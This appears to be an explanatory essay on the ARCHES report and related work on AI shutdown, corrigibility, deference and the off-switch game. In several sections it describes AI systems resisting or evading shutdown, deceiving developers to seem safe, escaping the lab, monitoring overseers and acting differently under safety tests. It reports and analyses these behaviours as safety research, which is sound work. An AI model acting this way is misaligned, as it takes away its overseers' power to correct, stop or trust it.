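# Human override and AI deference in ARCHES as remedies for unrecognized misalignment and involuntary deployment

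## The two failures: misalignment nobody noticed and deployment nobody authorized

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), or ARCHES, Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger of the Université de Montréal examine how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction and what might prevent it. They classify the ways a catastrophic AI system could come into use, then discuss 29 directions of technical research that might help. Some of these directions concern human override, meaning commands such as shutdown that take precedence over every other instruction to a system. Another concerns deference, meaning that a system leaves certain decisions to people. How much either could help depends partly on whether the dangerous system came into use because its developers missed the danger or because they saw it but lost control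 of the system anyway.

Critch and Krueger wrote mainly for AI researchers who already had some interest in the topic. They focused on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because extinction is relatively concrete and most people agree on wanting to avoid it. They do not argue that extinction from AI is likely, and they do not rank the 29 research directions. Keeping only the harmless ones would have left "a very empty document", so they instead discuss how each direction could backfire. Critch describes *ARCHES* on its web page as very far from a final statement on the subject.

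Critch later rated ten existing research areas for their helpfulness in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a post from November 2020. Interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) received 8 out of 10 and preference learning 1 out of 10. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. The table has no row for shutdown, corrigibility (a system's cooperation with attempts to correct it) or deference, so it gives no direct estimate of how helpful those remedies are.

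### Prepotence, survival and deployment

ARCHES calls an AI system *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that is both highly significant and unstoppable. The change must be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It is unstoppable if no group of people alive at the time could halt or reverse it, even if everyone in the group agreed that it should end. Merely altering the character of the change does not count as stopping it.

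A system can meet both clauses without being smarter than people in every domain. Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might be enough: doing science and engineering better than the world's human experts combined, copying itself and consuming resources too fast for anyone to intervene, and manipulating whole nations into giving up control. They compare the second to a virus, which has no general intelligence but can kill a large animal if it gets past the immune system. Accordingly, when the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2020), Critch's institute at Berkeley, announced the report, it described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive before it.

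The unstoppability clause matters for override because a system is not prepotent if people can still halt the transformation by switching it off. Critch's web page describes prepotent AI more loosely, as "impossible or very difficult" to turn off through coordinated human effort, which leaves a little room for an off switch that the strict definition rules out.

A prepotent system might still be good for people, so Critch and Krueger use human survival to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. A *misaligned prepotent AI* (MPAI) is a prepotent system whose deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. This definition is narrower than the usual sense of "misaligned", which covers any system at odds with what its users or makers want, and it excludes a system that would leave people alive but miserable. Critch and Krueger accept this exclusion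 because it is hard to say what alignment with all of humanity would mean, whereas extinction is easier to recognize. Critch's later post uses a broader standard that includes any risk comparable to extinction in its moral significance.

The *human fragility argument* in ARCHES explains why a prepotent system would be likely to make the Earth unlivable for humans. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and narrow ranges of temperature, pressure and radiation, while machines can work without most of these. Most possible states of the Earth would kill us, just as most randomly chosen planets would. A system that unstoppably transforms the planet, and whose developers took no care to keep humans alive, will therefore probably leave the Earth in one of those states. The argument is weaker for developers who do take care. Critch and Krueger don't estimate how much care would be enough.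 They cite a theory that tightly coupled complex systems fail by default, but also studies of well-run hazardous organizations that went decades without an incident.

More recent writers tend to speak of "loss of control", which only partly matches prepotence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the phrase to systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Prepotence covers only the impossible cases. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found no agreed definition and proposed grading events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Their top grade, "strict" loss of control, covers harm that is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. MPAI belongs in this grade, but a prepotent system that humanity survives is harder to place because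 its effects are permanent without being maximally severe.

"Deployment" also has an unusually wide meaning in ARCHES. An *MPAI deployment event* happens when someone puts an MPAI into use, and it also happens when a system already in use turns into one. Because every MPAI is prepotent and every prepotent system is transformative (it meets the impact clause), the three thresholds can only come in one order:

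*T*(transformative) ≤ *T*(prepotent) ≤ *T*(MPAI)

After the first moment, people might still be able to reverse what is happening. After the second, they cannot reverse it but may be able to influence its course. After the third, they can no longer prevent extinction. The three moments can coincide, if a team releases a finished MPAI, or be far apart, if a product in ordinary use gains abilities over time. A shutdown could still work during any gap before the second moment.

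### Four questions about the developers

Critch and Krueger classify MPAI deployment events with a decision tree. Its questions are about the people who built the system, because the intended readers are AI developers.

1. Was there no single team primarily responsible for the MPAI? Then the event is Type 1a, *uncoordinated development*. For example, one group runs a powerful system that lacks some key ability, another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it, and the system picks the algorithm up.
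2. If there was a responsible team, did it fail to recognize that the system was or would become prepotent? Then the event is Type 1b, *unrecognized prepotence*.
3. If the team recognized the prepotence, did it fail to recognize that the system was or would become misaligned? Then the event is Type 1c, *unrecognized misalignment*.
4. If the team recognized that too, did deployment happen without its voluntary permission? Then the event is Type 1d, *involuntary deployment*.
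5. Everything left over is Type 1e, *voluntary deployment*, by developers who are indifferent to human survival, who hope to threaten an enemy, or whom someone has talked into it with confusing moral arguments.

Each question arises only if the answer to every earlier one was "no". So in a Type 1c event, the developers knew or suspected they had built something unstoppable but wrongly thought humanity would survive it. In a Type 1d event, they knew the danger and had not consented to the deployment.

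The tree therefore sorts events first by what the developers knew and then by how the system was released. Suppose thieves copy a prepotent system from a laboratory and run it, and it proves unsurvivable. The event is Type 1c if the laboratory believed the system was aligned, and Type 1d if it knew the system was misaligned. A safeguard against theft could prevent some events of both types, because "unrecognized" and "involuntary" are not separate physical routes to disaster.

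Critch's later taxonomy, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), sorts societal-scale harms from AI, a far wider class than extinction, by who was accountable and what they intended. Of its six types, "bigger than expected" is close to unrecognized prepotence in ARCHES, and "worse than expected" is close to unrecognized misalignment. *TASRA* has no separate type for involuntary deployment. It puts laboratory leaks under "bigger than expected", along with products that spread further than their makers foresaw. The ARCHES classification is better for judging override and deference, because developers who know that a system is dangerous can prepare for its escape, while those who think it is safe have much less reason to.

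### Misalignment nobody noticed

In the ARCHES example of Type 1c, a well-meaning team builds a system that it knows or suspects to be prepotent, intending to use it to make some positive and permanent change in the world. The team overestimates how well aligned the system is and deploys it. The misalignment may be present from the start or develop once the system is in use.

This result could come from an honest mistake or from deception by the system. In discussing hidden capabilities under Type 1b, Critch and Krueger describe two ways such deception might arise, and they extend the concern to misalignment. First, developers who discard systems that look dangerous may be left with some that merely look safe. Second, a system that can plan and reason about people might learn, in pursuit of its assigned objective, to get around measures meant to block its deployment. Neither explanation requires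 deciding whether a machine can have intentions.

Developers could make the problem worse through ordinary engineering choices, such as rewarding a system when people find its explanations of its decisions convincing. Critch and Krueger warn that this amounts to training the system to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake. They want explanations that inform the overseer, though this is harder to measure than whether the overseer is satisfied.

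Misalignment can also go unnoticed even when the system does not deceive its developers. In a fictional story by Critch and Russell, a technology company with over a billion users releases an email assistant that drafts replies and privately explains to the user why each reply is a good idea. The assistant gets positive feedback each time someone sends a suggested message. Users accept more suggestions when the explanations make them nervous about offending people, so the assistant gradually teaches them to be secretive and anxious. It takes years for everyone to notice, because the company measured how much people used the assistant but not how it affected them. The story illustrates how a team could monitor a system closely and still miss the harm by measuring the wrong thing. It is not evidence of how likely Type 1c is, since the events are invented and stop well short of extinction.

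Critch and Krueger call for a rigorous discipline of alignment to prevent unrecognized misalignment. They also call for ways to detect misalignment in systems already in use, including systems that may be hiding it.

### Deployment nobody authorized

For Type 1d, ARCHES describes a scenario in which a careful team has built a system it suspects is both prepotent and misaligned, and is running experiments to learn more about the risks. The team would presumably have security measures, but they fail and the system gets out. ARCHES has two headings for such *release events*.

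An accidental release is the team's own mistake. Critch and Krueger compare it to a meltdown at a nuclear power plant, where someone is responsible even though no one intended it. In an unauthorized release, the system gets out against the team's wishes. Hackers might break into the code base, or a military or terrorist group might seize it by force, and the people who then deploy the system may not know what they have taken. Finally, a running copy of the system might acquire its own deployment as a goal and find a way to achieve it. The system could end up run by an outsider with bad intentions, an outsider unaware of the danger, or nobody.

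*Conversion events* turn a system that is already in use into an MPAI. This can happen through the system's interactions with the world after deployment, if its developers set too few controls on them. It can also happen without any change to the system itself. For example, a war could destroy so many resources, or so much of humanity's ability to coordinate, that people could no longer survive effects of the system that they could have coped with before. If the system does not adjust to their new weakness, it becomes an MPAI.

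Conversion fits awkwardly under Type 1d. Critch and Krueger limit their examples of this type to events the developers see coming, because earlier questions in the tree have already removed the unforeseen ones. Few developers would foresee the particular war that makes their product lethal. If they did not foresee it, the event belongs under Type 1b or 1c instead, so a conversion's place in the tree can depend on what the team expected, which outsiders might never learn.

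Competition makes both failures more likely. A team racing a rival may take effort away from alignment, which raises the risk of Type 1c, and good security is hard to build in a hurry, which raises the risk of Type 1d.

### Comprehension, instruction and control

Critch and Krueger treat the use of AI systems as a kind of delegation. Successful delegation needs three human abilities, which they illustrate with a chief executive, Alice, and her employee, Bob.

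*Comprehension* is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Alice needs some idea of how Bob works and what he can do before she can rely on him. *Instruction* is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Alice has to explain her wishes in a way Bob will understand, and instructions to an AI system may be code, training data or typed requests. *Control* is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation involving the system, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. If Bob starts to behave erratically, Alice can cancel his computer account, shut him out of the building or fire him, and his colleagues will then generally stop going along with his plans.

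Critch and Krueger distinguish control from instruction, though they partly accept the objection that pulling out a plug is also an instruction, one that takes effect through the laws of physics. They argue that the plug is still a special channel because it has a different design and purpose from the keyboard and can override whatever was entered there. Some technologies lack such a channel. The internet, for example, has no owner, and nobody could easily shut it down by legitimate means.

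Control is the fallback when comprehension and instruction fail, because it requires less of the person using it. Alice can cancel Bob's access without working out why he has gone wrong or how to instruct him to correct it. She does have to notice that something is wrong, and her measures have to work whether or not he cooperates. Critch and Krueger expect research on comprehension and instruction to help with control but not replace it, since instructions are bound to fail sometimes. They classify their research directions on shutdown, corrigibility and deference as control research.

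## Shutdown, corrigibility and deference, and the risks each is meant to reduce

Critch and Krueger mainly discuss override in the form of a shutdown command. Such a command can fail if stopping the system itself causes harm, or if the system prevents people from stopping it. It also can't help if nobody thinks to issue it. Three research directions in ARCHES roughly match these problems: safe shutdown and handoff (Direction 9), corrigibility (Direction 10) and deference to humans (Direction 11).

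### Stopping, not resisting and asking first

Suppose a hospital machine gives patients anesthetic. It has a safe shutdown if a nurse can stop it at any moment and take over a stable patient. It is corrigible if it never hides the stop button or talks the nurse out of pressing it. It is deferential if it asks patients before each dose and accepts a refusal. A machine could have any of these properties without the others. For example, it might shut down safely but hide the button, or never hide the button but drug people who would have refused.

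*Safe shutdown* is hard to define. Defining it as the point at which a system stops controlling its environment would count cutting off an aircraft's autopilot in mid-flight as a success. People usually want a *handoff*, in which the system passes control safely to humans or to other systems. Critch and Krueger suggest a working definition for experiments: "entering a state from which a human controller can proceed safely". Early tests could use other AI systems as inexpensive stand-ins for the human.

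Almost every computer system has a shutdown procedure, but Critch and Krueger found little work on methods that would carry over from one system to another. One exception is Electric Elves, an assistant that researchers at the University of Southern California used for six months to schedule meetings, order meals and find presenters. It decided when to pass a decision to someone else by weighing how good that person's decision was likely to be, the chance of getting an answer in time and how much harm a delay would do. A handoff also has to suit the person receiving it. A self-driving car, for example, must give the driver enough time to react.

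ARCHES takes its definition of *corrigibility* from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, which calls a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. Critch and Krueger compare an incorrigible system to an employee who uses legal technicalities or manipulation to avoid being fired. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that Soares and colleagues wanted the system not only to tolerate the off switch but also to avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

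*Deference* means leaving certain decisions to humans, possibly even when the system believes it knows better. In the ARCHES example, Dr. Betty is confident that her patient Allan should have an anesthetic to help him sleep. The law requires his consent, and she expects him to say no. She must still ask and accept his answer, rather than slip the drug in with his other medicines. This is deference because she leaves the decision to him despite her confidence. A doctor or machine that consulted people only when unsure would not be deferring in this sense.

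In practice, corrigibility and deference differ in who has to act first. A corrigible system cooperates when someone intervenes, but that person must already have noticed a problem, whereas a deferential system brings the decision to a person, who might then notice one.

### Which remedy goes with which risk

Critch and Krueger give two kinds of reasons for pursuing a research direction. A "scenario-driven motivation" describes how the research could reduce the risk of extinction, usually with reference to one or more risk types. An "instrumental motivation" describes how it could help other research directions. The table lists the risk types cited in the scenario-driven motivations. Types 1a to 1e are the deployment events from the decision tree. Types 2b (economic displacement of humans by AI systems) and 2c (human enfeeblement, meaning physical or mental decline) are social conditions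 that make those events more likely.

| Research direction | Deployment events | Social conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 9: Shutdown and handoff | 1b, 1c | 2b, 2c |
| 10: Corrigibility | 1c | none |
| 11: Deference to humans | none | none |
| 17: Human oversight at each level of an AI hierarchy | 1a, 1b, 1c, 1d, 1e | 2b, 2c |
| 28: Security against unauthorized modification | 1a, 1b, 1c, 1d, 1e | none |
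| 29: Stable roles for humans alongside AI | none | 2b, 2c |

Shutdown and handoff methods could reduce the risks of unrecognized prepotence (Type 1b) and unrecognized misalignment (Type 1c) by making it easier for people to regain control of a malfunctioning system while its effects can still be stopped. These methods are less directly linked to social conditions, though regular handoff drills might give people paid work and keep their skills up.

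ARCHES links corrigibility to only one type of risk, unrecognized misalignment (Type 1c). Developers might give a system the wrong goals, or the wrong instructions for working out its goals, and deploy it without noticing. Once they discover the mistake, they can fix it only if the system lets them modify or disable it.

Critch and Krueger justify deference entirely by its help to three other research directions, and give it no scenario of its own. It could support corrigibility, because a system needs to seek out correction to stay corrigible, particularly before decisions that might make it harder to correct. It could make AI systems more useful in a chain of command that includes humans (Direction 17). And if deference survived as systems evolved and copied themselves, it might help keep a place for humans in an economy full of machines (Direction 29).

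The section of ARCHES on controlling a single system never mentions involuntary deployment (Type 1d). To reduce that risk, Critch and Krueger call for measures to help well-meaning developers recognize and prevent harmful uses of their inventions. Deference connects to Type 1d mainly through Direction 17, *hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning*, in which AI subsystems send questions up a hierarchy when they lack the information or training to act safely. Humans could answer these questions at the top level only, or at most or all levels.

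Critch and Krueger favor having humans throughout the hierarchy, partly because existing laws and norms of accountability suit hierarchies. They compare it to auditing. California requires charities with at least $2 million in annual revenue to hire an independent accountant to audit them, whereas the state's tax board would be overwhelmed if it tried to audit every company itself. Similarly, people at each level of an AI hierarchy could enforce company policies against Types 1b, 1c and 1d, and national or international laws against Types 1a and 1e. People would follow these rules partly because individuals who neglected their duties could be punished.

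Suppose a subsystem inside a laboratory is about to copy a dangerous model to an outside server. If it defers, it first submits the decision to the person responsible for that level, who can refuse. Deference could plausibly prevent an involuntary deployment this way, but only if the subsystem submits the decision and the person understands the request. ARCHES lists several ways human oversight could fail. A company might employ too few people in the hierarchy, either to move faster or to avoid accountability. Those it does employ might be unable to understand the systems' reports, or reluctant to raise concerns about a catastrophe that has never happened.

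Direction 29, on *human-compatible equilibria*, adds a less direct route from deference to risk reduction. These equilibria are economic and social roles in which there is little incentive to replace a person with an AI system. Critch and Krueger illustrate the lack of such an equilibrium with a business owner who outsources her blog's layout, then its headlines and finally whole posts to a firm that specializes in search rankings. The direction lists only displacement and enfeeblement as risks, but ARCHES suggests elsewhere that enfeebled people might mismanage dangerous technologies, which could raise the chance of Types 1a to 1d. So deference might help preserve human roles, which might preserve human competence, which might prevent an accidental release. This chain has too many uncertain steps to count as much of a remedy.

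Direction 28, *reimplementation security*, explicitly addresses Type 1d and is closer to ordinary computer security. It includes obscuring a system's code, letting developers work on the system without seeing all of that code, and restricting access to hardware that could be used to reverse-engineer it. These measures can conflict with corrigibility. Critch and Krueger warn that a powerful incorrigible system might use the same techniques to keep all humans from correcting it.

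ARCHES also suggests building systems that are uncertain about where they are running (Direction 20). A system that thought it might be running on a hacker's computer might take extra precautions before a drastic action, such as disabling part of an electrical grid. This could help after a theft, when the developers' off switch may be out of reach. However, a system able to reason about its surroundings might also recognize a safety test and behave differently during it.

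### When obedience would be dangerous

Too much deference could also be catastrophic. Critch and Krueger imagine a system that runs a city's electrical grid and defers to a single person's decision to shut it down. Many people could suffer or die as a result, and Critch and Krueger suggest that larger failures of this kind might one day threaten human existence. They propose studying the balance between deference and autonomy experimentally. A good handoff procedure would also help, since competent backup operators could keep the power on.

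Another response, in Thorstad's 2026 paper, is to limit the duty to shut down to specified circumstances. For arguments about extinction, these are cases where the system's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. In such cases, the system should shut down on request and not try to prevent such requests. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals competently. A grid controller that refused a careless order to black out a city would not violate this duty.

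Thorstad also drops a common requirement that systems never try to bring about their own shutdown. A system that is about to cause a catastrophe does nothing wrong by encouraging people to turn it off.

The limited duty works well in the power-grid case, but someone has to decide whether the circumstances apply. If the system decides, the flaw that makes it dangerous might also make it judge wrongly. If humans decide, the duty is closer to ordinary obedience and the power-grid problem returns, although requiring several people to agree would make that problem less severe.

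Thorstad goes further and questions whether a system that meets the limited duty is difficult to design. People often argue that it is, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that a system may have many goals, including respect for human preferences and welfare, and that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many of them. The argument for difficulty therefore needs further assumptions about which goals the system has and how it weighs them.

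In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley gave a more formal argument about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies several standard conditions of rational choice and cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent shutdown whenever it prefers the outcome it expects if it stays on.

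Thorstad replies that the model leaves out the request. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, yet still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, a shutdown request can change an agent's beliefs by giving it evidence that carrying on may be disastrous. It can also change what the agent wants to do, if the agent cares about respecting people's wishes. The idea that a request carries information is central to the off-switch game, a model of when a machine would let a human switch it off.

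Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar reached a conclusion similar to Thornley's by considering situations an agent never encountered in training. They assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. In some new situations, most of those sets of rewards favor avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because current systems generalize. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

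These replies show that the arguments for difficulty are incomplete, but not that shutdown is easy. The difficulty depends largely on why a system would cause extinction. An urgent human warning might be enough to stop a system that had not foreseen extinction as a side effect, but a system that understood the consequences and was indifferent to them would learn nothing new from the warning. Thorstad holds that people who expect such indifference need to argue for it. A system can be imperfectly aligned, after all, without being willing to kill everyone.

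Some proposed solutions to shutdown resistance reduce performance. Thorstad's example is a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter existence. In one coin-collecting game, an agent gets two moves, or five if it first reaches a button that extends the game. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button and collect both coins. An agent trained with this method chooses at random between the short game and the long one, so it collects fewer coins on average. Adding more coins to the long game can increase the loss without limit. Such a "safety tax" may be acceptable if resistance to shutdown is likely and catastrophic, but a developer would want good evidence of that first.

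### Who may give the order

Critch and Krueger discuss two shutdown rules for a committee that oversees an AI system. The committee could require full consensus, but then a single holdout could keep a dangerous system running. It could instead let any member order a shutdown alone, which would allow one person to stop a useful system. Perhaps one person should not be able to shut down a power grid, for example.

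ARCHES gives a reason to let each committee member shut the system down alone. Each group on the committee might be willing to expose the world to some risk for the sake of its own aims, but under this rule the system keeps running only while every member finds its risks acceptable. The rule works best when shutdown is easy and safe and the members represent different interests. It would be a poor fit for the power grid unless there were a reliable handoff.

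Individual authority is also open to abuse. A malicious person who gained control of a shutdown mechanism could threaten to turn off something that society relies on. Critch and Krueger would therefore give access only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and make that access revocable. They also see this danger as a general reason not to build AI systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm. Even without malice, members who often disagreed about whether the system was working properly might shut it down so frequently that it became useless.

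The system might also find out what the committee is discussing. A member who suspects misalignment may then hesitate to propose a shutdown, since the others might vote it down and the system might take steps to make a later shutdown harder. Private meetings and good computer security are the obvious protections. Critch and Krueger also suggest designing the system to ignore anything it learns about the committee's private discussions. But people might then fail to notice leaks, because the system would never act on them.

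### Shutting down many systems

According to *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the side effect that comes up most often in ARCHES is a false sense of security, which shutdown procedures can create. Turning off a system that distributes a country's food might be politically impossible, even though shutdown is a sensible remedy for most simple machines. A procedure that reliably powers down simple systems might also fail on one that can run copies of itself elsewhere before it stops. Developers who relied on such a procedure because it had always worked before would be more likely to overlook misalignment.

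Shutting down many systems at once creates new problems, even if each can be shut down safely on its own. A hospital's patients are safe if one doctor takes a sick day, but not if all the doctors do so at once. A partial shutdown can also be worse than none. Pilots can normally take off safely, but doing so would be extremely dangerous if air traffic controllers around the world were on strike, so any procedure that removes the controllers should also ground the pilots.

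Critch and Krueger don't propose a research direction for these problems. Existing methods for shutting down parts of computer networks seem to rely on components that follow fixed rules rather than learned behavior. Most descriptions of these methods are in patents, which contain enough detail to settle ownership disputes but are not written to teach the methods.

An operation repeated many times must also be very reliable each time. Critch considers an AI-related operation that happens a million times and must never cause a disaster. Being just 55% confident that every instance will be safe requires being about 99.99994% confident in each (0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55). This calculation treats the instances as independent. If copies of a system share a flaw, they may all fail together, so testing them separately would reveal less than the number of tests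 suggests.

Critch's broader concern in the November 2020 post is that aligning individual systems is not enough for existential safety. Alignment usually means getting a system to do what its users or makers want, and most research on it considers one human and one AI system. Critch believes progress on this problem will bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time for international treaties. Many systems, each serving its own user, could then make the world too complicated for people to understand or govern.

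In the comments under *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that alignment directly reduces the risk of very competent systems doing things nobody wants, because it gives developers more control over what their systems are trying to do. He added that organizations could use aligned systems, and that those systems could represent people in existing institutions such as markets and democracies. Critch replied that giving everyone more power to pursue their own aims does not automatically make a society better at surviving, and that systems also need to fit into society, for example by being transparent and recognizably fair. He attributed the largest share of existential risk, though not necessarily most of it, to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

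The same objection applies to an off switch that only a system's owner can use. The owner may be satisfied with a system that is harming everyone else, or may fear that turning it off would let competitors get ahead. But Critch argues in his post that governments find it easier to demand a safety measure once researchers have shown that it is feasible. This suggests that a working method for shutting down many systems safely would make it harder for companies to claim that a legal requirement to do so was unreasonable.

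## Why a machine would let itself be switched off: the off-switch game and its limits

A safe shutdown procedure is no use if the machine disables it first. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, describes the incentive a machine has by default to resist shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a machine's only goal is to fetch coffee, which it values at 10, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone is worth 8 to the machine and disabling it is worth 10, so it will disable the switch if doing so reduces that value by less than 2. It would do this to get the coffee, even if it had no fear of death.

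Designers could reward a machine for shutting down, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. If it is too small, the machine still resists, and if it is too large, the machine tries to get someone to switch it off. Soares and colleagues wanted a machine that would shut down when someone pressed a button, would neither prevent nor cause the pressing, would build the same behavior into any new machines it created, and would otherwise do its job normally. One approach is to make the machine indifferent to shutdown by giving it the same reward it would have received by carrying on. But an indifferent machine has no reason to keep the button working. None of the proposals they examined clearly met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

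### The off-switch game

Soares and colleagues took the machine's goal as given and tried to add a willingness to shut down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead proposed a machine that tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. Such a machine can treat the human's decision to switch it off as evidence that it was about to make a mistake. Critch and Krueger draw on this idea when they discuss corrigibility.

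The game has one human and one machine, which is considering a single action. The action is worth an amount *U* to the human, and *U* is negative if the action would do harm. She knows *U* but can't fully explain her preferences, so the machine has only a set of probabilities for it. Its aim is to get her the highest payoff. It moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of *U*.
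- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can defer, by telling her what it plans to do and waiting. She then either allows the action, for a payoff of *U*, or switches the machine off, for a payoff of 0.

A faultless human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Deferring to her therefore pays whichever is larger, *U* or 0. This is never less than the machine would get by acting, and never less than it would get by switching itself off. The same holds for averages over everything the machine thinks possible:

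average of max(*U*, 0) ≥ max(average of *U*, 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the machine's better alternative. Deferring is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is fairly confident the action is good. This is a version of a familiar point in decision theory, that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

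The proof depends on the human's choice being related to *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, the press would give the machine no information about *U*, and waiting for her could never beat the better of the other two options.

### A worked example

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who made no mistakes would allow the action only when it was worth +10, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

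Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. She allows the good action with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. Deferring is better than switching off unless she is wrong more than about 43% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for machines that are more confident that the action is good.

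| Machine's probability that the action is worth +10 | Act | Switch off | Defer | Deferring is best if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14*e* | *e* is below about 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | *e* is below about 0.095 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10*e* | never better than acting |

A machine that is 95% confident will defer to someone who is wrong one time in 20, but not to someone who is wrong one time in eight. A machine that is certain expects to gain nothing by deferring to anyone. It expects a faultless human to approve the action, which yields the same 10 as acting without asking, and a fallible one to sometimes block it. Because the machine decides based on its beliefs, it has no reason to defer even if the action is really worth −20 and the human would certainly have stopped it.

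Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and reached a similar conclusion. Uncertainty about the human's preferences makes the machine more willing to defer, and human error makes it less willing. Sometimes the machine is right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

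People can also seem more error-prone than they are. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the machine, because she may choose differently on different occasions. In the worked example, this would raise the machine's estimate of *e* and could stop a confident machine from deferring.

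Developers can't solve the problem just by making machines extremely uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The incentive to defer can also weaken as the machine learns. In the basic game, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information itself and then decide whether to act.

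### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

The proof assumes that the machine has accurate probabilities for what people want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when it doesn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns people's preferences from their behavior.)

In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value the risky action has. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, which causes the machine to value the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty machine therefore values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. There is a 5% chance that the machine is faulty and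 the action is really worth −50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever orders the human gives.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine still calculates that carrying on is better than stopping, and so ignores the command. It is uncertain about the value of carrying on, but both values it considers possible are positive. Because it has ruled out a negative value, the human's order to stop can't change its decision.

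Carey then considers a machine with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown commands. The human can now order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which gives an expected payoff of 0.9. But this works only if the machine can't get around the rule. If the faulty machine can reach the risky outcome by a route that prevents anyone from giving the command, it will.

Adjusting the rewards doesn't reliably prevent this. A large reward for shutting down makes working machines shut down along with faulty ones, so nothing gets done. Giving a machine the reward it would have earned by carrying on works if avoiding the switch would slightly lower its reward, but fails if avoiding it would slightly raise its reward, as it might if the machine could use the switch's parts for something else.

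Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could check rigorously and that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious mistakes. The machine would also need some incentive to keep the module and no incentive to damage or ignore it. Developers would still have to build this one component correctly, but they wouldn't need a complete account of what people might want.

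An incorrect prior (the machine's starting probabilities) is a form of unrecognized misalignment. Careful developers would fix a prior that they knew was wrong, so the errors left in a finished machine are mostly ones they missed. These errors can remove the machine's reason to defer, so the off-switch game gives the least protection when the developers' mistake is also a mistake in the machine's beliefs about what people want. This is a serious weakness for Type 1c events, in which developers wrongly believe that a prepotent system is aligned.

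However, the prior doesn't have to be perfect. In the worked example, a machine that gives the harmful outcome a probability of only 5% will still defer to a careful person, even if the true probability is much higher. Errors are dangerous when they make a machine dismiss the possibility of harm or underestimate people's ability to recognize it.

### The cost of obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what is lost when a machine obeys every order. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly orders a machine to take an action. The machine uses the orders to estimate what she cares about, then decides whether to obey. If she sometimes gives bad orders and the machine's model of her is right, a machine that acts on its best estimate does better on average than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only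 the orders that are best for her.

The result can reverse if the machine's model omits something the person cares about. In simulations, machines whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Machines whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues conclude that developers should err on the side of including too many features.

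They also suggest a test for missing features. The machine obeys every order during a trial period and checks how often it would have obeyed if free to choose. A machine with a sound model should nearly always agree with the first order from a new person, so if it often disagrees, its model is probably wrong and it should stay obedient.

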